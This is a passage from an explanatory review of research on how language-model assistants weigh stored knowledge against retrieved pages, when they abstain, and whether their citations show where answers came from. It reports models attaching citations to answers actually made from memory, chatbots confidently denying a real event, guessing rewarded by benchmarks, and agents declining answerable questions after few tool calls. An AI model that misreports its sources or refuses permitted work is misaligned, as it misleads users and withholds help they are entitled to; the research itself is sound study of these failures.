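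The five steps may not show how a model decides. When the researchers inserted a false statement that there was no conflict and that the model should trust the page, Gemini's accuracy fell from 78 to 28 per cent. The same statement hardly affected three Claude models, although the steps had improved their accuracy on altered pages by 2 to 5 points. The second step is also weak because the model can already see the page when it gives its "stored" answer.

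Running all five steps takes about three times as much computation as an ordinary answer, so the researchers tried using them only when another prompt detected a strong conflict. This method sent 30 per cent of the altered pages through the five steps and scored 68.5 per cent, one point more than expected from choosing the same number at random.

### Signals about a conflict

In *Seeing through the Conflict*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) calculate three numbers and add them to the model's input as learned vectors, instead of asking the model to describe the conflict. The first measures whether the question and the retrieved page are about the same subject. The second is meant to measure whether they are factually consistent. The third, "self-answerability", estimates whether the model can answer from memory. The second number is puzzling because it compares the page with the question, not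 with the model's stored answer, and a page can't contradict a question that states no answer.

When each question came with one page from the top of Google's results, Llama 3 8B scored 54.8 per cent with this method and 51.2 per cent with the best competing method. The method also corrected more of the model's wrong stored answers when the page was right. On one set of questions, it corrected 69 per cent of them, compared with 42 per cent for an ordinary prompt.

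The evidence on false pages is contradictory. According to the abstract, the method cut the rate at which misleading pages overrode the model's answer by 29 points. But in the results table, where lower is marked as better for this measure, the ordinary prompt scores 19.5 and the new method 61.9. One of them must be wrong, so the study doesn't show whether the method makes models safer against false pages.

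The study also found that models switched to the page's answer about 42 per cent of the time when the self-answerability score was below 0.3, but only 4 per cent of the time when it was above 0.7. Ye and colleagues therefore suggest trusting memory when the score is above 0.7 and otherwise examining the page.

### Training a model to use both sources

Training can change the balance between memory and retrieved text even when that isn't its purpose. Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that training a model to follow instructions can make it rely less on supplied text when that text conflicts with its memory, according to the summary in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026).

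Other training methods directly target the balance between memory and retrieved text. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) describes a 2023 system called DisentQA, which learned to give the answer from memory and the answer from the page side by side, without choosing between them. A 2025 method called situated faithfulness has a model decide how much to trust the page based on its confidence in its own answer, which brings back the problem of confident but outdated answers.

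Reinforcement learning seems a natural way to teach a model to choose between its memory and retrieved text, since it rewards right answers whatever their source. But a model with a retrieved page in its input mostly bases its answers on that page, so training has few chances to reward answers from memory.

*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) addresses this with three kinds of training example, which its authors call policies:

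- The model answers from the question alone.
- The model answers from the question and the page.
- The software takes the answer from the question alone and trains the model to give it, or avoid it, with the page present.

The method compares the answers from the second and third policies in one group. Each answer's advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages it, is

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation

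Suppose a model gives four right answers from memory and four wrong answers based on a false page. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5. The answers from memory get an advantage of +1 and the page-based answers get −1, so the model learns to keep its answer despite the page. If the page is correct and memory is outdated, the signs reverse. The page-based answers also get a second advantage, calculated by comparing them only with each other.

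The method then multiplies the negative advantages of answers from memory by a factor between 0.01 and 1, so that a run of helpful pages doesn't train the model out of using its memory. This also weakens what the model learns from cases where its memory is outdated. The paper acknowledges this risk, using the example of a country with a new capital, but relies on the extra advantage for page-based answers to counter it.

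On one set of questions with false pages, the trained model scored 37.3 per cent. Ordinary reinforcement learning with the pages scored 19.7 per cent, and an untrained model scored 8.1 per cent with the pages and 25.8 per cent without them. Accuracy reportedly did not fall when the page was fully correct. Of the methods here, this one has the best reported results on both false and fully correct pages.

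Those results depend on an answer key from the time of training. A model that learns to keep giving a coach's name when retrieved pages falsely contradict it may still give that name after the club appoints someone else. To teach the model to tell true reports of changes from false ones, the training set would need both, along with enough stable facts for the model to learn which kinds of answer to keep.

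### Invented conflicts and real changes

None of the results above comes from a test built on facts that changed after a model's cutoff. ClashEval, context-aware decoding and its variants, the five-step prompt and the reinforcement learning method were all tested on altered or specially written pages. TrustMargin used ordinary Wikipedia passages, and Ye and colleagues used Google results for one of their tests. Some stored answers in those two tests may have been outdated, but the researchers didn't report them separately. Wallat and colleagues, by contrast, used facts that changed in 2025 to test their prompts with dates and advice on mutability.

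The difference matters because several of these methods treat confidence as evidence that memory is right, and a real change doesn't lower that confidence. Suppose the model's self-answerability for the coach is 0.95, the same as its confidence at the cutoff. Under the rule from Ye and colleagues, the assistant would trust memory, although the name has only a 45 per cent chance of being right 1.5 years later. Multiplying the score by the chance that the coach hasn't changed, exp(−rt), would lower it to 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, and the assistant would examine the page. The score for Soto's birthplace would stay the same because its rate of change is zero. The studies above don't test this adjustment, which would also need a reliable estimate of how often the fact changes.

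## Declining to answer, and answering with a date

Sometimes neither memory nor retrieved text is good enough. A search may return nothing useful, or the assistant may have no search tool. It can then respond in four ways:

- A *plain answer* presents the fact as current: "The transport minister is Smith."
- A *dated answer* gives the time to which it applies: "Smith was the minister when my training data ended, in June 2026."
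- A *conditional answer* depends on something the assistant can't check: "Smith, unless there has been a reshuffle since."
- *Abstention* means declining to answer, ideally with a reason or a suggestion of where to look.

Whether the assistant should decline or answer with a date depends on the question. If a user asks for the current price of bitcoin, a remembered figure is almost certain to be wrong. Stating the date of that figure would make the answer true but useless to someone about to buy, so the assistant should decline and point to an exchange.

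Declining to say who holds a ministerial post would withhold useful information. Suppose the post changes hands every five years on average, the cutoff was 1.5 years ago, and the model was 95 per cent confident at the cutoff. A plain answer has about a 70 per cent chance of being right (0.95 × 0.74). The dated answer is still 95 per cent likely to be right, because nothing that happened after the cutoff can make it false. The conditional answer is about as safe, and it also shows the user what to check.

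Questions about events missing from the model's training data are harder to answer. On 3 January 2026 the United States captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. A model trained before then has no stored answer when asked whether this happened, and a plain "no" would be wrong. It can truthfully answer that its training data ends on a given date and contains no such event, but that the event may have happened since.

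### When a plain answer is worth the risk

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses w points, and abstaining scores 0. An answer with probability p of being right then earns p − w(1 − p) on average. This is above zero when

p > w / (1 + w)

If a mistake does three times as much harm as a right answer does good, w is 3 and the assistant should answer only when it is more than 75 per cent confident. The threshold is 50 per cent for w = 1 and 90 per cent for w = 9. An assistant that is 70 per cent confident of the minister's name should decline to give it if w is 3, but should answer if w is 2, because the threshold is then 67 per cent.

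The rule fails if p is the model's confidence at its cutoff. For the football coach, a model that compares 95 per cent with the 75 per cent threshold will answer, for an expected average of 0.95 − 3 × 0.05 = 0.80 points. The name is right only 45 per cent of the time, so the real average is 0.45 − 3 × 0.55 = −1.20. Adjusting p for drift corrects this. Confidence in a plain answer about the coach then drops below the threshold between five and six months after the cutoff, and confidence in one about the minister does so after about fourteen months.

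A dated answer about the coach brings p back to 95 per cent, but it is less useful because the user wanted to know about today. If it scores half a point when right, it averages 0.95 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.05, or about 0.33. A user who overlooks the date will treat it as a plain answer, which averages −1.20. Abstaining is therefore better if more than about a fifth of users overlook the date. The date also has to be right. Llama 3.3's knowledge of economic figures ended ten quarters before its published cutoff, so a date based on that cutoff would be misleading.

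### Scoring that rewards guessing

Most tests of language models set w to zero. The threshold is then zero too, so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this helps explain why models still make things up after extensive training. Developers tune models to do well on such tests, and a model that says "I don't know" when uncertain will score below an otherwise identical one that guesses. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday, although the prompt asked for an answer only if it was known.

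OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reviews ten popular tests and finds that nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded scale, but may still rank "I don't know" below an answer containing invented facts. Adding a search tool doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still scores better than abstaining when the search fails. The paper also points out that better models will still need to abstain sometimes, because some questions have no available answer.

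Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold t in their instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. This is the formula above, rearranged. A threshold of 75 per cent therefore means a deduction of 3 points, though their paper prints 2, which doesn't fit its own formula. They want mainstream tests to adopt this scoring, because a few specialised hallucination tests can't outweigh the many tests that reward guessing.

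Ideally, the deduction for an error would reflect the harm it does, but the researchers consider that impractical because the harm depends on the user and the task. They also acknowledge that right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories. A dated answer doesn't fit any of them well.

It is also unclear whether models would follow a stated threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that Kalai's group tested this with four leading models in a 2026 version of their work. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75 and 90 per cent all four would have scored higher by never answering.

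Moon then tested 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With a stated threshold of 75 per cent, they abstained on 20 per cent of questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised that to 91 per cent. With this line in place, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 per cent should have increased abstention, but lowered it by 0.8 points. The prompt's wording affected abstention far more than the threshold did. The threshold had little effect even when the prompt included the probability that the model's answer was right. A high abstention rate is therefore weak evidence that a model abstains based on how likely its answer is to be right.

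Training may work better than instructions. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that a single model can learn to adjust its behavior to the stated threshold. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for "I don't know" reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Moon found, however, that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on some thresholds did not consistently follow others.

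Software outside the model can also apply the threshold to a confidence score, so that raising the threshold never produces more answers. But the score must be calibrated. When Moon calibrated it on one set of questions and used it on another, it did worse at 75 per cent than the simple instruction about abstaining. Drift makes calibration even harder.

### "I have no record of this" and "this did not happen"

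Within hours of the raid on Venezuela, the magazine *Wired* asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). Perplexity also denied the capture and suggested that claims about it came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake, according to Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*.

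Both of the products that failed could search the web. The version of ChatGPT that *Wired* used had a training cutoff of September 2024. On 5 January, researchers at Columbia's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave ChatGPT the same prompt, and it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the researchers attribute the earlier failure to the software not running a search. A Perplexity spokesperson told *Wired* that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", so it used less computing power on the answer. *Wired* called such errors "expected behavior" for models with old training data. The Tow Center calls them a product defect, because the companies advertise web search as the way to keep answers current.

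Searching does not always prevent a denial. In a test by the news site Republic World (2026), ChatGPT drew on news articles and social media posts about the capture but treated them as speculation and rejected the premise. Most of the other chatbots answered accurately. These are single tests of products that change often, so they don't establish how common such denials are.

Perplexity correctly described Maduro as the president "as of late 2025", but the date did little good because Perplexity had already told the user that the capture had not happened. A dated answer helps only if the date applies to the denial as well.

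Whether a missing record is evidence against an event depends on when the event would have happened. The odds that it happened are multiplied by

chance of no record if it happened ÷ chance of no record if it did not

If the United States had captured a president two years before a model's cutoff, the training data would almost certainly mention it. The chance of finding no record might be 0.01 if the capture happened and close to 1 if it didn't, so the missing record makes the capture about a hundred times less likely. For a capture after the cutoff, the chance of finding no record is 1 either way, so the missing record doesn't change the odds. A model can still consider a capture unlikely because captures are rare, but people are also much more likely to ask about one after it has happened.

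*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) measured how often models confuse these two statements. It used the video game Minecraft, whose makers regularly add new items, and gave models only wiki pages from before April 2025. One of its 300 unanswerable questions asks how many armor points copper horse armor gives. The answer is 4, but the wiki did not document the item until July 2025.

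- Gemma 4 replied that the pages did not contain the answer and that it would need to know whether the item existed.
- Qwen3 32B claimed that the armor was "not a recognized item in the game" and would provide 0 points.
- Llama 3.3 70B, without any pages, made up a value of 8.

Only the first counts as a correct abstention. The researchers tested 27 models and found no significant link between correct abstention and a model's size or release date. Without retrieval, turning on step-by-step reasoning significantly lowered correct abstention in 8 of the 13 models where it is optional, and raised it in none. Most of the lost abstentions became denials. This result changes if denials count as abstentions, so a test that combines the two could miss the problem.

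Developers could also train a model to make the distinction. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) describes training examples set in a fictional timeline, in which the model's knowledge ends in December 2035. The preferred response is to say that the model has no record of an invented event if it is dated before the cutoff, and that the event falls after the cutoff if it is dated 2036 or later. In both cases the training discourages a confident, made-up answer.

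### Declining after a search

After a search, the assistant must judge whether the results contain enough to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines context as sufficient if a plausible answer to the question exists given the information in it. A page stating that Ali lives in Paris is not sufficient to show which country he lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It would be sufficient if it also stated that he took a train from Paris to Marseille.

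The definition of sufficient context doesn't require the answer to be true, so it can be used when nobody knows the right answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro applied it correctly to 93 per cent of 115 human-labelled examples. But under this definition, a 2023 article that names a club's coach is sufficient context for "Who coaches the club?", even if the coach has since left. For changing facts, the test should be whether the page supports an answer for the date the user has in mind.

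In Joren and colleagues' experiments, models abstained less often when they were given documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84 to 52 per cent, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100 to 19 per cent. Much of this drop is the intended effect of retrieval, since many of the documents contained the answer. But the models also often gave wrong answers when the documents were insufficient.

A rule to abstain whenever the context is insufficient would block many correct answers. Models were right on 35 to 62 per cent of such questions, often because they already knew the answer or could fill a gap from memory. The researchers instead used the sufficiency label and the model's confidence to predict errors, and had the model decline the questions it was most likely to get wrong. Among the questions it still answered, the share it got right rose by 2 to 10 per cent.

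Thakur and colleagues found that a single search made models more likely to abstain correctly in 38 of 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting. This is consistent with the earlier result because Joren and colleagues counted abstentions on all questions, including those the documents answered, while Thakur and colleagues counted only questions whose answers were missing. A list of horse armor that omits copper also gives a model a concrete sign that something is missing.

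Letting models request up to two more rounds of searching undid part of this benefit. Correct abstention fell significantly in 30 of the 40 combinations, while accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 68.5 to 69.3 per cent. Supplying ten passages instead of five also lowered correct abstention. Extra results on the right subject can make an answer seem better supported than it is.

Xie and colleagues' tests on unanswerable questions also suggest that searching does harm, but one small model had a large effect on their average. With search, Hermes 3 3B's rate of correct refusals fell from 60.8 to 27.5 per cent, while the average for the other eight models fell by only about 2.5 points. Models abstained more often when the retrieved text included evidence that the question had no answer.

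An assistant that searches repeatedly has no single point at which to check whether it has sufficient context. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a research assistant with a simpler rule, which is that the model must quote a sentence that supports its answer or abstain. This rule would catch the invented value for copper horse armor, but a sentence naming a former coach would pass, so the rule also needs to cover the sentence's date.

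Commercial assistants sometimes decline to answer after searching. In Pathirage and Srijomkwan's test, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast each declined 12 per cent of the news questions. Some of these refusals were probably right, because the questions referred to an article without naming it or had faulty answer keys.

### The cost of declining too often

An assistant that always declines never gives a wrong answer, so a measure of abstention also needs to count the answers the assistant withholds. *FinCutBench* (2026) tested five models on multiple-choice finance questions about January to September 2026, with and without an "I don't know" option. The last column of the table shows the results with that option, scored by the scoring rule with w = 3, under which always abstaining would score 0.

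| Model | Right when it had to choose | Declined when allowed | Right when it then answered | Score at w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.8% | 96.4% | 98.4% | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.7% | 87.4% | 75.6% | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 37.5% | 84.6% | 69.9% | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 35.6% | 82.9% | 57.0% | −0.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 38.0% | 63.7% | 52.2% | −0.33 |

Being able to decline helped every model at this penalty, since they would have scored between −0.85 and −1.58 if they had been forced to choose. GPT-6 Astra almost never made a mistake, but it probably declined many questions it could have answered. Its training data runs to the end of April, so it covers the first four of the nine months. If the questions were spread evenly over the months and the model guessed at random on the last five, it must have been right about 90 per cent of the time on the first four.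 It would have scored about 0.27 by answering only those questions.

Models can also give up before using their tools properly. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested how well agents could answer questions about changes in land use from satellite images. GPT-6 Astra declined in 39 per cent of its attempts at questions that required recognising features, typically after two or three tool calls and mostly without looking at an image. It declined 25 of these questions in all three attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those correctly every time. Questions about land use are very different from questions about who holds an office, but an assistant that declines after one weak search would make the same mistake.

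Whether this caution is worthwhile depends on how serious an error is. On questions that needed a map, Astra declined in 58.5 per cent of attempts and was right in 98.0 per cent of the rest. Claude Sonnet 5.5 declined in 8.9 per cent and was right in 75.9 per cent of the rest. Under the scoring rule, Sonnet scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 1.35 times the credit for a right one, and Astra scores higher if the penalty is greater.

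Models could give dated answers to some of the questions they refuse. Van Adrichem and colleagues asked models about the latest instance of recurring events, such as which city hosted the most recent Summer Olympics. Models trained on example conversations refused 54 per cent of these prompts and made up an answer to 5 per cent. A model trained on data up to 2023 could instead have replied that the latest Summer Games in its data were in Tokyo, which would be true and would show the user that it might not know about later Games.

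Adding a disclaimer about the training cutoff to every answer avoids refusals, but it doesn't help users decide which answers to check, because the disclaimer is the same for Juan Soto's birthplace as for the football coach. As a detector of outdated answers, it has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as guessing. If 80 of 100 answers concern permanent facts, 80 of the disclaimers are unnecessary, and users may learn to skip the other 20, though none of the studies above measured this. An assistant could instead add a date only when the estimated risk that a fact has changed exceeds, say, 20 per cent, which would soon happen for the coach's name but never for Soto's birthplace.

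## Whether a citation shows where an answer came from

A date on an answer shows the user that the information may be old, but a link to a web page suggests that the assistant has just looked the fact up. Sometimes the assistant did not use the page to produce the answer, even though the link is accurate.

### Support and provenance

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, illustrate this with a question about the capital of Germany. A search returns one document stating that the capital is Berlin and another stating that Berlin has the best nightlife. The model answers "Berlin" and adds a citation. There are at least three ways this could have happened:

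- The model read the answer in the document about the capital and cites that document.
- The model already knew the answer, found that the document about the capital agreed, and cites it.
- The model already knew the answer and cites the document about nightlife because the word "Berlin" appears in it.

A cited passage supports a claim if it states or implies that claim. If an answer about the capital cites a document about nightlife, anyone who opens the document can see that it doesn't support the answer. It is harder to check where the answer came from. If the answer cites a document about the capital, the user sees the same words and the same citation whether the assistant used that document or its memory. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues use the term post-rationalisation for answering from memory and then attaching a citation that fits. They call a citation faithful only if the document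 supports the statement and also influenced it.

With Berlin, the difference hardly matters. With the football coach, it can make an old answer look freshly checked. Suppose the model remembers Smith, who has a 45 per cent chance of still being the coach. Old match reports stay online, so suppose a search finds at least one page naming Smith 99 per cent of the time if he is still there and 80 per cent of the time if he has left. A model that answers "Smith" from memory and cites whichever page agrees will nearly always have something to cite. The citation raises the chance that the answer is right only to

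(0.45 × 0.99) / (0.45 × 0.99 + 0.55 × 0.80) = 50 per cent.

A user who opens the link and finds last week's match report has good evidence for the name, however the model arrived at it. But most users may never open the link. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

### Moving a citation with four words

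Wallat, Heuss and colleagues looked for post-rationalisation in Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere built for answering from retrieved text. They gave it questions with five Wikipedia passages each. They then copied a short phrase from its answer, added it to a different passage and asked again. The model cited the altered passage 12 per cent of the time when the passage was about an unrelated subject, 57 per cent when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55 per cent when the model had already cited it for something else.

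These rates were not compared with how often the model would have cited the same passage without the added phrase. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) make that comparison in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. When they added no words, the model gave the same answer again, so a passage it had already cited for another statement was still cited in every case. Counting any citation of such a passage produced rates of 79 to 90 per cent that had nothing to do with post-rationalisation. The 55 per cent figure from 2024 may have the same problem.

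Their main test avoids this problem by adding words only to a retrieved passage that the model did not cite. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then copied four words of that answer to the end of a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but now cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still in its input.

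Khan and Bhuyan ran this test on Qwen2.5 7B and on three search agents that other groups had trained from it. Those groups used reinforcement learning and rewarded the agents mainly for right answers. The table shows how often the citation moved to the altered passage.

| Question set | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
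| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (other web text) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

The researchers estimate the original model's rate on Wikipedia questions at roughly one citation in seven. That matches NQ and HAGRID, but the rate across all three Wikipedia sets is 13 per cent, or about one in eight. The researchers can't explain why the rate on other web text is so much lower.

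Training for right answers did not make citations more faithful. The study was large enough to detect a change of about 7 points, and the only clear difference was that R-Search did 3 points worse than the original model on web text. The lack of improvement is unsurprising because an agent still earns the full reward for a right answer when it cites the wrong passage. Khan and Bhuyan suggest adding a penalty during training whenever a citation follows planted words.

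The comparison has limits. Every model received the same five passages, but the agents had learned to run their own searches and might cite differently when they do. The altered passage also contains words from the answer, so a model that cites it may only be following the instruction to use the passages. Above all, the test doesn't show that an answer came from memory, because the model may have read about Ledger in the right article and then attached the wrong citation.

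### Changing a value in every passage

A more direct test is to make the passages contradict the model's first answer. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, published in November, do this in four steps:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and adds citations.
2. Software finds a number, often a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages.
3. The software replaces that number with a false one throughout the passages, including their titles.
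4. The model answers the question again.

If the new answer contains the false number, the model used the passages. If it repeats the original number, which is no longer in any passage, the model used its memory. The researchers discard answers with neither number, about a fifth of the total.

After the software changed the year to 1952 in passages about *Smokey and the Bandit*, one model still dated the film to 1977 and cited three of those passages. Given altered passages about the iPhone, the same model answered that Apple released the first one on 29 June 1967. The iPhone answer is absurd, but its citation correctly shows where the model got the date.

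The researchers tested six open models on 800 questions each. The table shows the share of usable claims that came from memory, followed by how often each type of claim carried a citation.

| Model | Claims from memory | Memory claims with a citation | Passage-based claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
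| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

The four larger models cited passages for 89 to 100 per cent of the claims they made from memory, about as often as for claims they took from the passages. Readers can therefore tell almost nothing from a citation about which source a model used. Within the Qwen family, larger models tended to answer from memory more often, though the researchers tested no model above 14 billion parameters.

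The rates depend on how far the software moves a date. For Qwen2.5 7B, 4.6 per cent of claims came from memory with a shift of 2 to 5 years, and 16.3 per cent with a shift of 120 to 200 years. For the 14B version, the figures were 8.5 and 17.6 per cent. The table uses shifts of 18 to 40 years, so some answers counted as memory may reflect good judgement, since there is reason to doubt a passage that puts an event in the wrong century. Real changes are usually plausible, so the results for the smallest shift are the best guide to how models treat them.

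The test may also miss some answers that came from memory. When the original passages agree with a model's memory, the model could answer from memory and still switch its answer once a passage contradicts it. Qwen2.5 7B could produce 220 of the original values without any passages, and it switched to the false value in 191 of those cases. These switches show that the model could use the passages, but not that its original answers depended on them.

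In about a quarter of its cases, Qwen2.5 14B reported the false value but also objected to it, which is more useful than either outcome. Asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, it gave the altered year, 2029, but warned that the dates seemed "unusually high" and might be a mistake. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as passage-based. Leaving them out would raise the model's memory rate from 13.3 to 20.0 per cent. Three human annotators judged 120 of this model's answers, and their majority view matched the software's label 83 per cent of the time. Most of their disagreements with the software arose because they usually attributed these objections to memory.

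### A leak through the titles

An earlier version of the test produced much higher rates because the software changed the text of each passage but mistakenly left the title unchanged. A passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" could give the year as 2029 in the text. If a model answered "2016", the software recorded the answer as coming from memory, though the model might have read it in the heading. The researchers found the problem when human annotators disagreed with 18 of the software's 97 labels, 15 of them because of the unchanged titles.

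They then changed the titles as well and dropped every case in which the question itself contained the value.

| Model and type of question | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, factual questions | 12.4% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, factual questions | 18.7% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, factual questions | 22.3% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, long explanations | 14.7% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, lists of answers | 16.2% | 2.4% |

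The mistake had roughly doubled the Qwen models' rates on factual questions and raised Llama's by about two fifths. The corrected rates are very rough for explanations and lists because they are based on only four answers from memory for explanations and three for lists. Before the correction, all five rates were between 12 and 22 per cent, and the researchers at first took this consistency as a sign of a sound result. Studies of conflict between retrieved text and memory could have a similar leak if they swap names in passages but leave the old name in a title.

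The share of Qwen2.5 7B's claims that came from memory also rose when the prompt included example answers, from 5.4 per cent with no examples to 12.6 per cent with four. The number of retrieved passages made no significant difference.

### How a model decides to cite

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) partly explain why a model might cite a passage it had not used, based on experiments inside Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model each question twice, once with a relevant document (for the capital of Uganda, a sentence naming Kampala) and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied parts of the model's internal computation from one run into the other and measured whether this made the model more likely to begin a citation or to end the sentence.

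The model's decision to cite a document depended heavily on whether names in the question also appeared in the document. Early layers marked "Uganda" in the question as a match, and later layers passed this mark on. Changing the internal state at that word, without changing the question's wording, could restore or remove the preference for a citation. The internal state at the answer itself, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences on that preference. The model can therefore produce an answer and decide to cite a document through partly separate processes.

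If other models work this way, they could easily cite an outdated page, since an article about a club's former coach contains the club's name as often as one about the new coach. But the evidence comes from one small model answering short questions that follow a template. Weakening the components that van Dort and Heuss identified also removed only 9 of 13 citations to irrelevant documents.

### Why support checkers miss the problem

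Developers often check citations with a small model that judges whether one text implies another. This works for checking whether a page supports a claim. If the claim is that Berlin is Germany's capital, the checker would reject a page about Berlin's nightlife and accept a page about Germany's capital. But even a better checker would accept the page about the capital whether or not the assistant had read it, because the claim and the page are the same in both cases.

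In Abbas and colleagues' test, a standard checker was no better than chance at telling claims made from memory apart from claims based on the passage, with an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.55 across the six models. Three other checkers did little better. The researchers attribute this to the limitation just described, that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with that memory.

That explains why checkers fail in ordinary use, but not in this test. The software had removed the original number from every passage, so the citation on a memory claim pointed to a passage that contradicted it. For Qwen2.5 7B, the cited passage contained the claim's number for none of the 35 memory claims, but for 96.5 per cent of the cited claims that came from the passages. Searching each cited passage for the claim's number would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. Yet the checker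 gave the memory claims a higher average support score, 0.33 against 0.21 for the claims from the passages. It evidently missed that the number was different when the rest of the passage matched the claim. A checker with this weakness might also accept a page about a club's new coach as support for a claim that names the old one.

Token probabilities give more information about where a number came from. Abbas and colleagues compared the model's probabilities at the disputed number with and without the passages, and achieved an average AUROC of 0.79. The comparison worked because a memorised number is already probable without the passages. But it mainly detects whether the model could produce the number from memory, and a model that could may still take it from the passages. Of the claims that Qwen2.5 7B could produce without passages, 13 per cent came from memory, compared with 3 per cent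 of the rest. An assistant would also have to guess which number in an answer to examine, which lowered the AUROC for that model from 0.76 to 0.67.

Whether to warn users about suspicious citations depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. If missing a citation on a memory claim is c times as bad as flagging a sound citation, a flag is worthwhile when its chance of being right exceeds

1 / (1 + c).

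If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent, and no model's flags were right more than 45 per cent of the time. If a miss is three times as bad, the threshold drops to 25 per cent. Flagging then cut the weighted total of errors by 32 per cent for Qwen2.5 14B, but by 7 per cent or less for the other five models.

### Citations in commercial products

Outsiders can rarely edit the pages that a commercial assistant retrieves, so they can't easily repeat the test with altered values on ChatGPT or Gemini. Most studies of these products measure whether the cited page supports the answer or whether the link leads to the right place.

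The best-known test is the Tow Center's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025. Researchers gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 articles by 20 news publishers and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which a Google search returned the original in the first three results. The tools answered more than 60 per cent of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, at 37 per cent, and Grok 3 the highest, at 94 per cent.

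Many citations were useless for checking an answer. Of Grok 3's 200 responses, 154 had links that led to error pages. DeepSeek named the wrong source for 115 of its 200 excerpts. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles, but only 15 of its responses included any sign of doubt. These mistakes may matter even to users who never follow a link. The article notes that the BBC found people trust an answer more when it cites a brand they trust, even if the answer is wrong.

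Identifying the source of an excerpt is an unusual task, and the researchers ran each query once. The products have also changed a great deal since early 2025. The Tow Center looked at AI search again in January 2026, but it examined the denials of Maduro's capture and did not repeat the test.

A broader study from October 2025, by the BBC and the EBU, an association of public broadcasters, used a different method, assessing how assistants answered questions about the news. It found a significant problem of some kind in 45 per cent of responses and a significant sourcing problem in 31 per cent. Gemini had sourcing problems in 72 per cent of its responses, while every other assistant was below 25 per cent. In its press release, the EBU (2025) also reports major accuracy problems, including outdated information, in 20 per cent of responses. The study found some improvement on an earlier BBC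 test. Petrova (2026) reports in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* that about one in nine claims in those summaries is still unsupported.

An assistant can also use a page without citing it. Amani and colleagues examined conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and answers from their own tests. They split the answers into claims and checked each one against the pages the assistant had retrieved. The citation right after a claim supported it in 30 to 46 per cent of cases, depending on the product and setting. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14 to 53 per cent of claims had support only in pages the assistant had retrieved but not cited. In the donated conversations, ChatGPT retrieved about 43 pages per prompt and cited about four.

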